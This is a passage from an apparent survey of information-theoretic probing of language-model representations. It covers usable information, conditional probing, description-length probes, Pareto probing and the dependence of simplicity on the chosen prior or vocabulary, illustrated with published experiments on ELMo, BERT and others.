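If every function is allowed, one of them returns the true probabilities for every x. Its KL term is zero, so the V-entropy equals the ordinary conditional entropy H(Y | X). Without an observation, the same reasoning gives H(Y), and the difference H(Y) − H(Y | X) is the mutual information.

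The colour of a disc in Othello shows how information can be present but not usable by a linear probe. Suppose a representation contained only two independent, evenly balanced bits: whether the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, and whether that player is black or white. Together they determine the disc's colour, so the mutual information between the representation and the colour is 1 bit. But the colour is the exclusive or of the two bits, which a linear probe can't predict better than chance, so the information usable by a linear probe is 0. Another layer that computed the exclusive or would raise the usable information to 1 bit.

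A researcher who trains a linear probe and subtracts its cross-entropy from H(T) gets the same number under either theory. Pimentel and colleagues interpret it as a loose lower bound on mutual information, while Xu and colleagues interpret it as an estimate of the information that linear functions can use. On the second interpretation, the gap between the probe's probabilities and the true ones is not an error if no linear function could have come closer.

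In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) accept the theorem about embeddings but conclude that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing". They point out that if every sentence were given its own arbitrary integer, those integers would have the same mutual information with any property as BERT's vectors do, yet BERT's vectors are obviously more useful.

Restricting the family also makes the quantity easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error for simple families typically shrinks inversely with the square root of the number of examples, but there is no such guarantee for very complex families. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that when the family is a large language model, one has to assume that training has found the best function.

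The disadvantage is that every result depends on the chosen family of probes. Xu and colleagues tested representations trained to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from one family of neural networks, and found that other families could still extract it. A finding that a representation contains no usable information about a concept therefore applies only to the probes tested, which matters if the purpose is to make sure nobody can recover the concept.

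*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument from representations to training data. The game-playing system AlphaZero reached superhuman skill without any human games, using only the rules and a learning algorithm, both of which are short to describe. Classical information theory implies that AlphaZero learned next to nothing, because its training only processed information already in the rules and the algorithm. The paper proposes measures of information for observers with limited computing power, under which computation can create information.

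### Subtracting what a baseline already provides

A high value of usable information may still come from something trivial, such as the word's identity. The usual remedy is to probe the representation and a baseline separately and subtract the baseline's score, as Zhang and Bowman did with untrained networks. Hewitt and colleagues show that this can fail, using the example of a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word alone doesn't determine it. Ambiguous words are fairly rare, so a probe on this representation would score worse than a probe on context-free word vectors. The difference would be negative even though the representation contains exactly the information that the word vectors lack.

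Their method, conditional probing, gives the baseline B to both probes. One receives B together with the representation R, and the other receives B together with a vector of zeros. The difference between their losses estimates

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

The extra step would change nothing with mutual information, because word identity is a function of BERT's vector. The vector therefore contains all the information that word identity does, and the gain defined by Pimentel and colleagues already equals the conditional mutual information. The two quantities differ for a restricted family of probes, because a linear probe may be unable to recover the word from a deep layer.

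The control-task experiments left open whether ELMo's first layer has more information about grammar than its second or only makes words easier to recognize. Hewitt and colleagues returned to this question using linear probes, with ELMo's layer of context-free word vectors as the baseline, and reported the results in bits.

| Property | Subtraction: layer 1 | Subtraction: layer 2 | Conditional: layer 1 | Conditional: layer 2 |
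|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For parts of speech, conditioning halved the difference between the layers, from 0.04 to 0.02 bits, so about half of the first layer's apparent advantage was information that the word vectors already supplied. The remaining 0.02 bits may not be meaningful, because the scores can be off by about 0.01 bits. In theory a conditional score can't be lower than the score from subtraction, but the sentiment score for layer 1 is lower by that amount.

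The result was clearer on RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve layers above its word vectors. Subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the information derived from context lasts much deeper into the network, and that the information that fades was already available from the word. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning did not change the pattern.

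### Floors and ceilings for published results

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, adds an upper reference point. The floor is the score that a researcher can reach from a simple description of the input, without the network. The ceiling is the best score possible from the full input, which no representation can exceed because of the data processing inequality. Garg then reports the share of the distance between them that a probe covers:

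share = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg applied this to four well-known claims about what language models represent. He computed the floors using linear and non-linear models that received short strings of characters or words from the text. For Othello, the models received the record of who placed each disc, without any flips. Scores are accuracies, except for places, which are scored by R², the share of variance explained.

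| Claim | Floor | Published probes |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.36 |
| Othello board as black, white or empty, linear probe | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Othello board as mine, yours or empty, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Truth, from comparisons of numbers to Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Age, gender, education and status of a chatbot's user | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.94 to 0.98 |

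The linear probe for black and white discs did worse than a model that ignored flips, so its 74% accuracy is not evidence that the network tracks flips. With "mine" and "yours" as labels, a linear probe covered 92% of the distance to the ceiling. The truth probes also did well when tested on a new kind of statement, even though the wording of number comparisons was no help with translations. The conversations used to test for user attributes were role-played and written to reveal those attributes, so a classifier could infer them from the text. Garg concludes that these scores neither establish nor rule out a representation of the user.

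For places around the world, character strings from the names alone gave an R² of 0.61. A probe with an R² of 0.6 would therefore have shown nothing beyond what the names give, but the published probes covered 63% to 77% of the distance from that floor to the ceiling. These shares are approximate, because Garg could not calculate the ceiling for places and set it to 1, which can only make them too low. The comparisons also mix linear probes with non-linear floors, so a probe can fall below the floor partly because it is linear.

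The ceiling matters most when the data change. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, which requires them to infer how much the true effects vary between studies. There was less to infer from a new kind of data, so the distance between floor and ceiling fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The gain from conditional probing also fell, from 0.58 to 0.31, but it was still about 95% of that distance. Without the ceiling, the smaller gain could be mistaken for a worse representation.

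Comparisons with a baseline can also reveal information that is missing from a model's answers. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) tested whether language models can identify which words in a text a speaker would stress. A linear probe on Qwen3.8 27B reached 66.7% accuracy in a three-way task. Because a more powerful classifier could learn much of the task by itself, the paper compares the same probe on the model's word vectors and on a layer that includes context. The contextual layer contained additional information, but the model's answers did not include it when the model was asked.

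The permitted family also affects whether two networks count as similar. In model stitching, researchers train a small map from one network's layer to another's and check whether the second network still works. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that the extra loss from stitching measures conditional usable information, relative to a family determined by the stitching maps allowed. Two representations can therefore differ when only rotations are allowed but be equivalent when more flexible maps are allowed.

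### When the probe has little data

The definition of usable information uses the best function in the family, however many examples it would take to find it. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) revised the earlier theory to include the amount of data. They imagine a reader who starts with prior beliefs, updates them on N labelled examples and then predicts new labels. Bayesian mutual information is the reader's average loss without the representation minus the average loss with it.

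This quantity can be negative. Suppose two fair coins are independent, but the reader believes that they are twice as likely to match as to differ. Without seeing the other coin, the reader's loss is 1 bit. After seeing it, the reader gives a match a probability of 2/3 and a mismatch 1/3. Each happens half the time, so the average loss is

½ log₂(3/2) + ½ log₂ 3 ≈ 1.08 bits

Seeing the other coin has made the predictions worse by 0.08 bits. With more examples, the reader would learn that the coins are unrelated and the harm would disappear.

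Pimentel and Cotterell measured this quantity in four languages, with training sets ranging from a single example to the whole collection. When probes had few examples of English grammatical relations, they predicted worse with representations from BERT and similar models than with no representation, because they overfitted the large vectors. FastText vectors improved predictions even then. With more data, the contextual models overtook fastText, and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, did best in English. As expected, random word vectors slowly approached fastText's score on parts of speech as the training set grew, because both identify the word.

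With unlimited data, Bayesian mutual information converges to ordinary mutual information if the true probabilities are among those the reader considers possible, and the theorem that embeddings add no information applies again. Otherwise, it converges to V-information. Neither limit reflects how quickly a probe learns, so Pimentel and Cotterell compare representations by their whole learning curves.

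## Measuring a probe by description length

A learning curve contains more information than a single accuracy, but two curves are hard to compare if they cross. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a measure that turns the whole curve into one number. Minimum description length (MDL) is the statistical principle that the best model of some data is the one that gives the shortest description of the model and the data together. Voita and Titov apply it to probes by imagining that one person has to send the labels to another.

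Alice has n representations and a label for each one. Bob has the same representations but no labels, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If there are K possible labels, she can spend log₂ K bits on each representation's label, or n log₂ K bits in all. This uniform code doesn't use the representations.

If Alice and Bob share a probe, Alice can send the labels in fewer bits. Information theory provides a code in which a label takes −log₂ p bits if the probe gives it probability p. A label with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 0.99 takes about 0.015 bits. The total is the probe's cross-entropy summed over the examples.

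But Bob doesn't have the probe. Alice trained it on labels he has never seen, so she must either send it to him or give him a way to rebuild it, and both add bits to her message. A probe that has memorized a long list of arbitrary labels may predict them very well, but Alice then has to send the list.

### Sending the probe

In a two-part code, Alice first sends the probe's weights θ and then the labels:

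L(θ) − Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

The first part corresponds to k, the length of the map in the counting argument. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a prior α, the probability density they assign to each setting θ of the weights, and on a precision ε for each of the m weights. Encoding the weights then takes −log₂(α(θ)εᵐ) bits.

Using the same precision for every weight is wasteful, because many weights can change slightly without affecting the predictions. The variational code therefore replaces the single setting θ with a distribution β over settings, which is narrow for weights that must be exact and wide for the others. Its length is

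KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

The first term is the code length of the probe and the second is the expected code length of the labels. For example, suppose the prior for a weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the weight has to be 1 with a standard deviation of 0.01, encoding it takes 6.6 bits. If a standard deviation of 0.5 is precise enough, it takes 1.2 bits. A weight whose distribution is the same as the prior takes no bits.

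The bits-back argument justifies counting fewer bits for vague weights. Alice uses a string of random bits to draw the weights from β. Once Bob has the weights and the labels, he can work out β and recover that string. The string could have been a useful message, so its bits don't count towards the probe's description length.

Alice chooses β to minimize the total length. In practice, a researcher replaces the ordinary probe with a Bayesian one and adds the KL term to its training loss. Voita and Titov used a prior that favours sparse probes, so training also removed neurons that added more to the total length than they saved.

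### Sending the labels in blocks

The online code, also called the prequential code, avoids sending weights. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its random starting weights and the training procedure. Alice sends a first block of labels with the uniform code. Both of them train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. If the blocks end at t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the length is

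L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their representations)

where i runs from 1 to S − 1 and θᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels.

Suppose Alice has 1,024 yes/no labels to send for each of two concepts. One concept follows a simple pattern in the representations, which the probe learns from the first block. The other assigns a random label to each word type, as in a control task, so the probe improves only as it trains on more of the words. The bits per label are invented for illustration.

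| Block | Labels in block | Regular: bits per label | Regular: bits | Random: bits per label | Random: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 64 | 1 | 64 | 1 | 64 |
| 65–128 | 64 | 0.1 | 6 | 1 | 64 |
| 129–256 | 128 | 0.1 | 13 | 0.9 | 115 |
| 257–512 | 256 | 0.1 | 26 | 0.6 | 154 |
| 513–1,024 | 512 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.3 | 154 |
| Total | 1,024 | | about 160 | | about 550 |

After training on all 1,024 labels, the two probes might fit the labels equally well, at 0.1 bits per label, or 102 bits in total. Voita and Titov interpret the rest of the online code as the part that describes the probe, which would be 58 bits for the regular concept and 448 bits for the random one.

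This interpretation isn't obviously right, because every bit Alice sends encodes a label. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, prove a version of it for neural networks in general. They imagine an ideal code for the trained weights, based on how often training would produce each setting if the inputs stayed the same and the labels varied. When training is deterministic, the online code is on average at least as long as the weights in this ideal code plus the labels encoded with the final network.

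The theorem assumes that the final network gives the training labels at least as much probability as an observer could, knowing its weights and the training procedure. Yang and colleagues explain that this fails if the network underfits, or if it memorizes so strongly that the weights almost identify the labels. Both are common in probing, since a linear probe may underfit a complicated concept and control tasks encourage memorization. In their tests on image classifiers, three networks with a training accuracy below 25% had a negative excess, although a description length can't be negative. The total online length remains valid in such cases, but its division into a part for the labels and a part for the probe becomes unreliable.

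### Control tasks measured in bits

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Sending the roughly 950,000 labels with the uniform code would take about 5,100 kilobits. Each table cell gives the real task first and the control task second.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, % | Variational code, kilobits | Online code, kilobits |
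|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

Layer 0 consists of ELMo's context-free word vectors. They identify each word, which is all the control task requires, but leave out the context that determines an ambiguous word's real tag. The probe is therefore more accurate on the control task than on the real one, and selectivity is −2.6. Description length reverses that order, because the memorized list makes the control task's code 64% longer than the real task's.

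The pruned probes show what the extra bits were used for. They started with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units, and training reduced them to the following sizes.

| ELMo layer | Real task | Control task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 406–33–49 | 427–214–137 |
| 1 | 664–55–35 | 824–272–260 |
| 2 | 750–75–41 | 815–308–481 |

At layer 1, these sizes imply about 40,000 weights for the real task and 307,000 for the control task. At 16 bits per weight, even the smaller probe would take up 640,000 bits, but the entire variational code, including the labels, is only about 85,000 bits. The code must therefore store most of the surviving weights at very low precision.

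Voita and Titov also tried ten settings of the probe, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units each. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the control task in eight of the ten settings, but the control task's code was longer in all ten, whichever coding method they used. The variational code for the real task stayed between 159 and 163 kilobits, while the one for the control task ranged from 254 to 336, so the size of the difference still depended on the probe. All ten probes were MLPs, so the experiment doesn't show how a linear probe would compare.

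The random seed also affected code length less than it affected accuracy. With one seed, accuracy was higher at layer 1 than at layer 2 (97.48% and 97.31%), and with another it was lower (97.38% and 97.48%). The code lengths for the two layers differed clearly with all five seeds.

Both codes for the real task are shortest at layer 1, but description length measures how hard the labels are to learn by any method, including predicting them from word identity. Conditional probing showed that about half of layer 1's advantage over layer 2 came from word identity.

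### Trained and untrained networks

For a second test, Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors but replaced all the weights above them with random matrices. They compared this network with the trained one on seven tasks, including semantic roles (who did what to whom), coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing), and relations (links between two nouns, such as instrument and user). Code lengths are in kilobits, with the trained network first.

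| Task | Layer 1, variational | Layer 2, variational | Layer 2, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 209 / 273 | 252 / 273 | 216 / 294 |
| Type of phrase | 603 / 877 | 719 / 875 | 680 / 1,074 |
| Grammatical relation | 80 / 103 | 94 / 103 | 82 / 106 |
| Named entities | 27 / 34 | 30 / 34 | 26 / 35 |
| Semantic roles | 228 / 306 | 272 / 306 | 245 / 363 |
| Coreference | 50.3 / 54.5 | 56.8 / 54.3 | 55 / 65 |
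| Relations | 8.0 / 9.7 | 8.4 / 9.7 | 8.6 / 11.7 |

If we also count the online code at layer 1, the trained network had the shorter code in 27 of 28 comparisons. The exception is coreference at layer 2, where the variational code was 56.8 kilobits for the trained network and 54.3 for the untrained one. The online code there was still shorter for the trained network. The Bayesian probe was also slightly less accurate on the trained network (90.3% versus 90.5%), while an ordinary probe was more accurate on it (92.2% versus 90.4%). The most likely explanation is that variational training produced a poor probe in this case.

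Voita and Titov present these results as evidence that description length shows differences that accuracy hides. But accuracy was also higher on the trained network in every comparison, and the differences look small partly because the scores are close to 100%. For parts of speech at layer 1, the error rate nearly doubled, from 2.2% on the trained network to 4.3% on the untrained one, while the online code grew by about half. Description length was most clearly useful on the control task at layer 0, where accuracy gave the opposite order.

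The labels also took far fewer bits to send with the untrained layers than with the word vectors. For parts of speech, the variational code was 483 kilobits with word vectors alone, 273 with untrained layers and 209 with trained ones. Untrained layers mix in information about neighbouring words, and this accounted for 210 of the 274 kilobits that trained layers saved, or about 77%. This contradicts Voita and Titov's statement that context helped the untrained network at most half as much as the trained one on every task.

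Researchers have since used the comparison with untrained networks to track learning during training. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (*PolyPythias*, 2025) studied 50 training runs of Pythia language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. They trained linear variational probes on seven tasks and divided each code length by the length for the same network before training. The ratio began to improve around step 1,000 of 143,000 and levelled off around step 10,000. Models above 100 million parameters ended with ratios 5 to 10 percentage points lower than smaller models on tasks about meaning, such as sentiment, but did about as well as them on grammar.

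Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, used the online code to look for gender in representations of about 396,000 biographies. Gender was easiest to compress at the last layer of the trained networks, but in some layers near the end it was easier to compress with random weights than with trained ones. Some methods of reducing bias made the models' outputs less biased but made gender easier to extract from their representations. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar count a layer as biased if gender is much easier to extract from it than from an untrained one, but code length doesn't measure whether the model uses gender in its decisions.

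*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) addresses that gap for a time-series model by combining an online code with a test that erases the concept from the representations. It also uses a control task, with the expectation that the probe can't compress the task's labels. That expectation is wrong for random labels attached to word types, which the layer 1 probe in Voita and Titov's experiment compressed from about 5,100 kilobits to 470.

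### Whether accuracy would be enough

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, argue that the problem lies more in the test data than in accuracy as a measure. They examined 17 datasets and found that many test items also appeared in the training data with the same label, so a probe could answer them from memory. They removed the items that a lookup table could answer and tested ordinary probes on the rest. On one part-of-speech dataset, an MLP probe correctly labeled 83.0% of the remaining words with trained BERT but only 28.0% with an untrained copy. Trained networks also did better than untrained ones on most of the other datasets.

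Filtering is a simple remedy when items repeat, and it makes accuracy much more informative, but it removes only the shortcuts that the lookup table can use. Description length penalizes memorization without requiring a list of shortcuts, although it doesn't identify which shortcut the probe used.

They also object that the penalty can't distinguish two representations. In classical statistics, describing a model with p parameters takes approximately (p/2) log₂ n bits for n examples, plus a constant that matters little when n is large. A linear probe has the same p on a trained and an untrained network, so the penalty should be the same for both.

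The formula is accurate only with far more data than these experiments had. A linear probe that chooses among 45 tags from ELMo's 1,024 activations has about 46,000 parameters, so with 950,000 labels the formula gives about 460,000 bits for describing the probe. The whole variational code at layer 1 was less than a fifth of that length, even with a larger probe. At these dataset sizes, the number of bits needed to describe a probe depends heavily on how precise its weights must be, which can differ between representations. Ray Choudhury and Kalra limit their criticism to large datasets like those they studied.

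### How many labels to send

A more serious technical problem is that the better of two representations can depend on how many labels Alice sends. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a label that says whether the number of 1s in certain positions of a d-bit string is odd. It compares the string itself with a copy of the label that is wrong with probability a. The noisy copy is useful at once but never gets better, while the string is useless until the probe has seen about d suitable examples. The probe can then use linear algebra to find the positions and predict every label.

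With d = 100 and a = 0.1, each label takes about 0.47 bits to encode given the noisy copy. Given the string, the first 100 or so labels take 1 bit each and the rest take almost none. The noisy copy therefore gives a shorter code for 100 labels (47 bits against 100), but the string gives a shorter one for 1,000 (about 100 bits against 470).

The same thing happened with real data. Whitney and colleagues encoded part-of-speech labels using ELMo's three layers. With 461 labels, the online code for layer 0 was 12% shorter than for layer 1. With 474,838 labels, the code for layer 1 was 43% shorter than for layer 0. A probe learns the most common tags quickly from layer 0's word vectors, but they limit its accuracy, which only matters once there are more labels.

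Dividing by the length of the uniform code doesn't remove the dependence on dataset size. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses this ratio to compare features of speech sounds across datasets of different sizes. But for the regular concept in the 1,024-label example, the uniform code is 1.8 times as long as the online code after 128 labels and 6.4 times as long after 1,024, even though the representation and the concept are the same.

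Whitney and colleagues propose to fix the quality of the predictor instead of the number of labels. The researcher chooses a target loss ε that counts as solving the task. If L(i) is the expected loss of a probe trained on i examples, the surplus description length is the total loss above the target:

SDL(ε) = Σᵢ max(0, L(i) − ε)

The sum runs over an unlimited supply of examples, but once the probe reaches the target, further examples add nothing. If the target is 0.1 bits, the regular concept in the 1,024-label example has a surplus of 58 bits, all from the first block. The random concept has a surplus of 448 bits so far, but this is a lower bound because its probe hasn't reached the target. A simpler version of the measure, called ε sample complexity, counts the examples the probe needs to reach the target.

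A lower bound is useful because it shows that the probe has not reached the target, whereas ordinary description length ranks representations even if none of them has solved the task. With 461 labels, no layer of ELMo reached the target of 0.1, so the new measures gave only lower bounds. With the full set of labels, the probe reached the target after about 238,000 labels at layer 1 and 475,000 at layer 2, and never reached it at layer 0. The surplus was 2.6 times as large at layer 2 as at layer 1.

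The ranking can still depend on the researcher's choice, now of ε rather than the number of labels. In the example with the noisy copy, a target of 0.5 bits gives the noisy copy a surplus of almost zero and the string a surplus of about 50 bits. With a target of 0.1, the string's surplus is about 90 bits and the noisy copy's is infinite. But unlike the size of a dataset, ε directly sets how well the probe has to predict. Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its loss as the target, which guarantees that the target is achievable. They acknowledge that the results also depend on the probe and how it learns. For example, a probe without the method from linear algebra might need far more than 100 examples to use the string.

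### From probes to fine-tuning

Surplus description length needs a target and enough data to reach it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, replace the target with the loss that the final model actually achieves on test data:

EDL = L_online − n × (test loss of the final model)

They developed this excess description length to study fine-tuning, in which the whole language model takes the place of the probe and its weights may change. They want to know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already had or teaches it a new one. This matters for safety because someone with few resources might be able to unlock a hidden ability with a handful of examples. Probing raises a similar question about whether a concept was already in the representation or the probe had to learn it.

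If every example gets its own random label, nothing the model learns helps with new examples, and the expected excess description length is zero however much it memorizes. But random labels assigned to word types give a positive excess, because a memorized label is still correct when the word appears in a new sentence. Excess description length therefore can't replace a control task as a test for that kind of memorization.

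The excess is also zero if the model could already do the task as well before training as after it. So a value near zero can mean either that there was nothing to learn or that the model had already learned the task, and we need the test loss to tell which. Overfitting can even make the excess negative. Donoway and colleagues use simplified models of learning to argue that the excess should grow differently with the number of examples in the two kinds of fine-tuning. A few examples may be enough to select an ability the model already has. For a new ability with many parts, the excess per example can rise until the training data cover most of those parts.

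## Which measure of complexity, and who chooses it

The measures described so far penalize a probe for memorizing labels, for the number of bits in its description, or for the number of examples it needs. A researcher could also penalize other properties, such as the number of parameters or the running time, and the choice can change which of two maps counts as simpler.

| Measure | What it counts | A way around it |
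|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Adjustable numbers in the probe | Store the labels in the digits of one number |
| Rank | Independent directions that a linear probe reads | Tune the weights very precisely |
| Nuclear norm | Overall size of a linear probe's weights | Scale up the activations |
| Bits under a prior | Length of the probe's description in an agreed code | Agree on a code in which the probe is short |
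| Memorization of shuffled labels | Random labels that the probe can fit | Build a fixed rule into the probe |
| Running time | Steps needed to reach an answer | Look the answer up in a table |

Parameter counts can be badly misleading. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, gives a formula with one adjustable number, α, that can reproduce any dataset:

f_α(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) arcsin √α)

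For x = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the formula returns the data points in order, each to about τ bits of precision. It learns nothing, because the digits of α store the data. To reproduce 1,000 points at 8 bits each, α needs about 8,000 bits, so this one-parameter model takes about 8,000 bits to describe.

Rank and nuclear norm apply to the weight matrix W of a linear probe. The singular values of W measure how strongly the probe responds along each of a set of perpendicular directions in the activations. The rank is the number of singular values above zero, and the nuclear norm is their sum. If we describe the weights using a normal prior, the length of the description depends on the sum of their squares. These measures can disagree about two probes of the same size:

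| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 3 and 0 | 2 and 2 |
| Rank | 1 | 2 |
| Nuclear norm | 3 | 4 |
| Sum of squares | 9 | 8 |

Probe A is simpler by rank and nuclear norm, but under a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1, probe B's description is about 0.7 bits shorter than probe A's.

Description length and running time can diverge far more. A program that decrypts RSA messages by trying every factor of the public key is only a few lines long but would run for longer than the age of the universe, while a table of a million messages and their decryptions is very long but gives answers almost instantly. Restricting probes to a small architecture also limits running time, since a linear or MLP probe of fixed size takes the same number of steps for every input.

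### Pareto probing

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) train many probes, rather than choosing one, and compare their accuracy at each level of complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The optimal probes form the Pareto frontier. To summarize the frontier in one number, they cap complexity, scale it to run from 0 to 1 and calculate the area under the frontier, called the Pareto hypervolume.

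For example, suppose one probe has an accuracy of 60% at a complexity of 0.1 and another has 90% at 0.5. The hypervolume is

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.69

A probe with 80% accuracy at a complexity of 0.7 would add nothing, because the 90% probe is both simpler and more accurate.

For each combination of language, representation and task, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues trained 100 linear probes, half with a penalty on the nuclear norm and half with a limit on rank. They also trained 50 probes with up to five hidden layers. They measured the complexity of these 50 probes by shuffling the labels among all the words in the training data and counting how many each probe could memorize. Unlike in a control task, each occurrence of a word gets its own label, so memorization shows up only on the training data.

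They argue that optimizing for either accuracy or simplicity alone gives useless answers. If only accuracy matters, the best probe is the best part-of-speech tagger anyone can build, and building one is ordinary engineering. A perfect tagger would also reveal nothing about BERT, by the theorem that embeddings add no information. If only simplicity matters, one-hot codes, which just identify the word, beat BERT. One-hot codes gave the best accuracy in all five languages tested under the tightest limits on the nuclear norm. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot codes and fastText vectors together beat BERT on parts of speech at every nuclear norm.

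One-hot codes do well partly because the nuclear norm penalizes only the weights that read the word vectors, not the vectors themselves. These experiments trained the one-hot words' vectors along with the probe but kept all other representations fixed, so the probe could store tags in the trained vectors without penalty. The other measure, which tests how well the probe memorizes shuffled labels, does detect this extra capacity. That may explain why the two measures' hypervolumes for Basque parts of speech disagree about one-hot codes and fixed random word vectors.

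| Complexity measure | One-hot codes | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Memorization of shuffled labels | 0.57 | 0.63 |

The order also reversed in Finnish, Marathi and Turkish, while in English the two tied on memorization. The comparison is imperfect because the nuclear norm experiments used only linear probes and the memorization experiments used mostly MLPs.

### Why the task has to be hard

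Simple probes predicted parts of speech almost as accurately as complex ones, so there was little trade-off between accuracy and complexity to measure. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues attribute this to the task being easy. A lookup table that gave each word its most common tag was right for 72% to 87% of words, depending on the language. A similar table for grammatical relations was right 58% to 68% of the time.

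They therefore turned to full dependency parsing, in which the probe has to find every word's parent and so recover the sentence's whole tree. Their probe was a standard parser without the LSTM that normally combines information from different words, so any information about context had to come from the representation. These are the hypervolumes when complexity is the probe's ability to memorize shuffled labels.

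| Language | Part of speech: BERT | Part of speech: fastText | Parsing: BERT | Parsing: fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| English | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Finnish | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Marathi | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Turkish | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.35 |

On parsing, BERT was clearly ahead of fastText in all five languages except Marathi, although the two had been nearly level on parts of speech in most of them. The paper concludes that contextual representations contain much more usable knowledge of syntax than the easy tasks suggested. The harder task didn't remove the problem with simplicity, since one-hot codes still did best when the nuclear norm had to be very small.

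### The problem of the prior

A description length depends on the code that sender and receiver agree on beforehand. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues point out that one can always "hack" the prior to favour a particular probe. An extreme prior could give a probability of 1/2 to one lookup table with a million entries, which would take 1 bit to describe. Less extreme choices matter too. Their paper treats a nuclear-norm prior as equivalent to a normal distribution, but a normal distribution penalizes the sum of squares, so the two priors rank probes A and B in opposite orders. The online code has no explicit prior over weights, but the agreed architecture and training procedure act as one because they determine which patterns the probe learns from few labels.

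Fixing the description language before anyone sees the labels prevents the worst abuse, which is tailoring the language to fit them. The counting argument then holds for any language, but it only rules out coincidence. Suppose the language we fix in advance includes the rules of Othello as a built-in function. A map that recovers the moves from the activations and replays the game could then be much shorter. If it returns the right boards, we can still rule out coincidence, but we can't conclude that the network had worked out the board, because the language supplied the rules. A short map is evidence about the network's own computation only if the language doesn't already contain that computation.

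Kolmogorov complexity seems to offer a way out. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string, such as a full specification of a map. Let K_P(x) be that length in a programming language P. The invariance theorem states that for any two general-purpose languages P and Q there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_P(x) − K_Q(x)| ≤ c

To prove it, we can put an interpreter for Q, written in P, in front of the shortest program for x in Q. The result is a program in P that outputs x and is longer only by the length of the interpreter, which doesn't depend on x. The same argument works with P and Q swapped. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives LISP and Python as an example of such a pair. It also notes that some universal machines don't qualify, such as one that reads its programs in unary, where writing the number q takes q symbols.

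The constant matters little for very long strings, but maps to human concepts can be short. Voita and Titov's variational code for parts of speech on ELMo's first layer took about 85,000 bits, including the labels. If an interpreter between two languages takes 100,000 bits, then under the theorem one of two maps of that size could be the shorter in one language and the longer in the other. More data can outweigh the constant when the aim is to rule out coincidence, but it doesn't help decide which of two fixed maps is simpler.

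The codes used to describe probes are usually not general-purpose languages, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. A linear probe, for example, can't compute an exclusive or, no matter how many bits we use to encode its weights.

### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 that simplicity depends on vocabulary. In the version in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), something is "grue" if it is green before January 1, 2030, and blue afterwards, and "bleen" if it is blue before that date and green afterwards. Every green emerald seen so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". We might prefer the first hypothesis because it doesn't mention a date. But people who had only the words "grue" and "bleen" would have to express it as "all emeralds are grue before 2030 and bleen afterwards", so they would find it the more complicated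 of the two.

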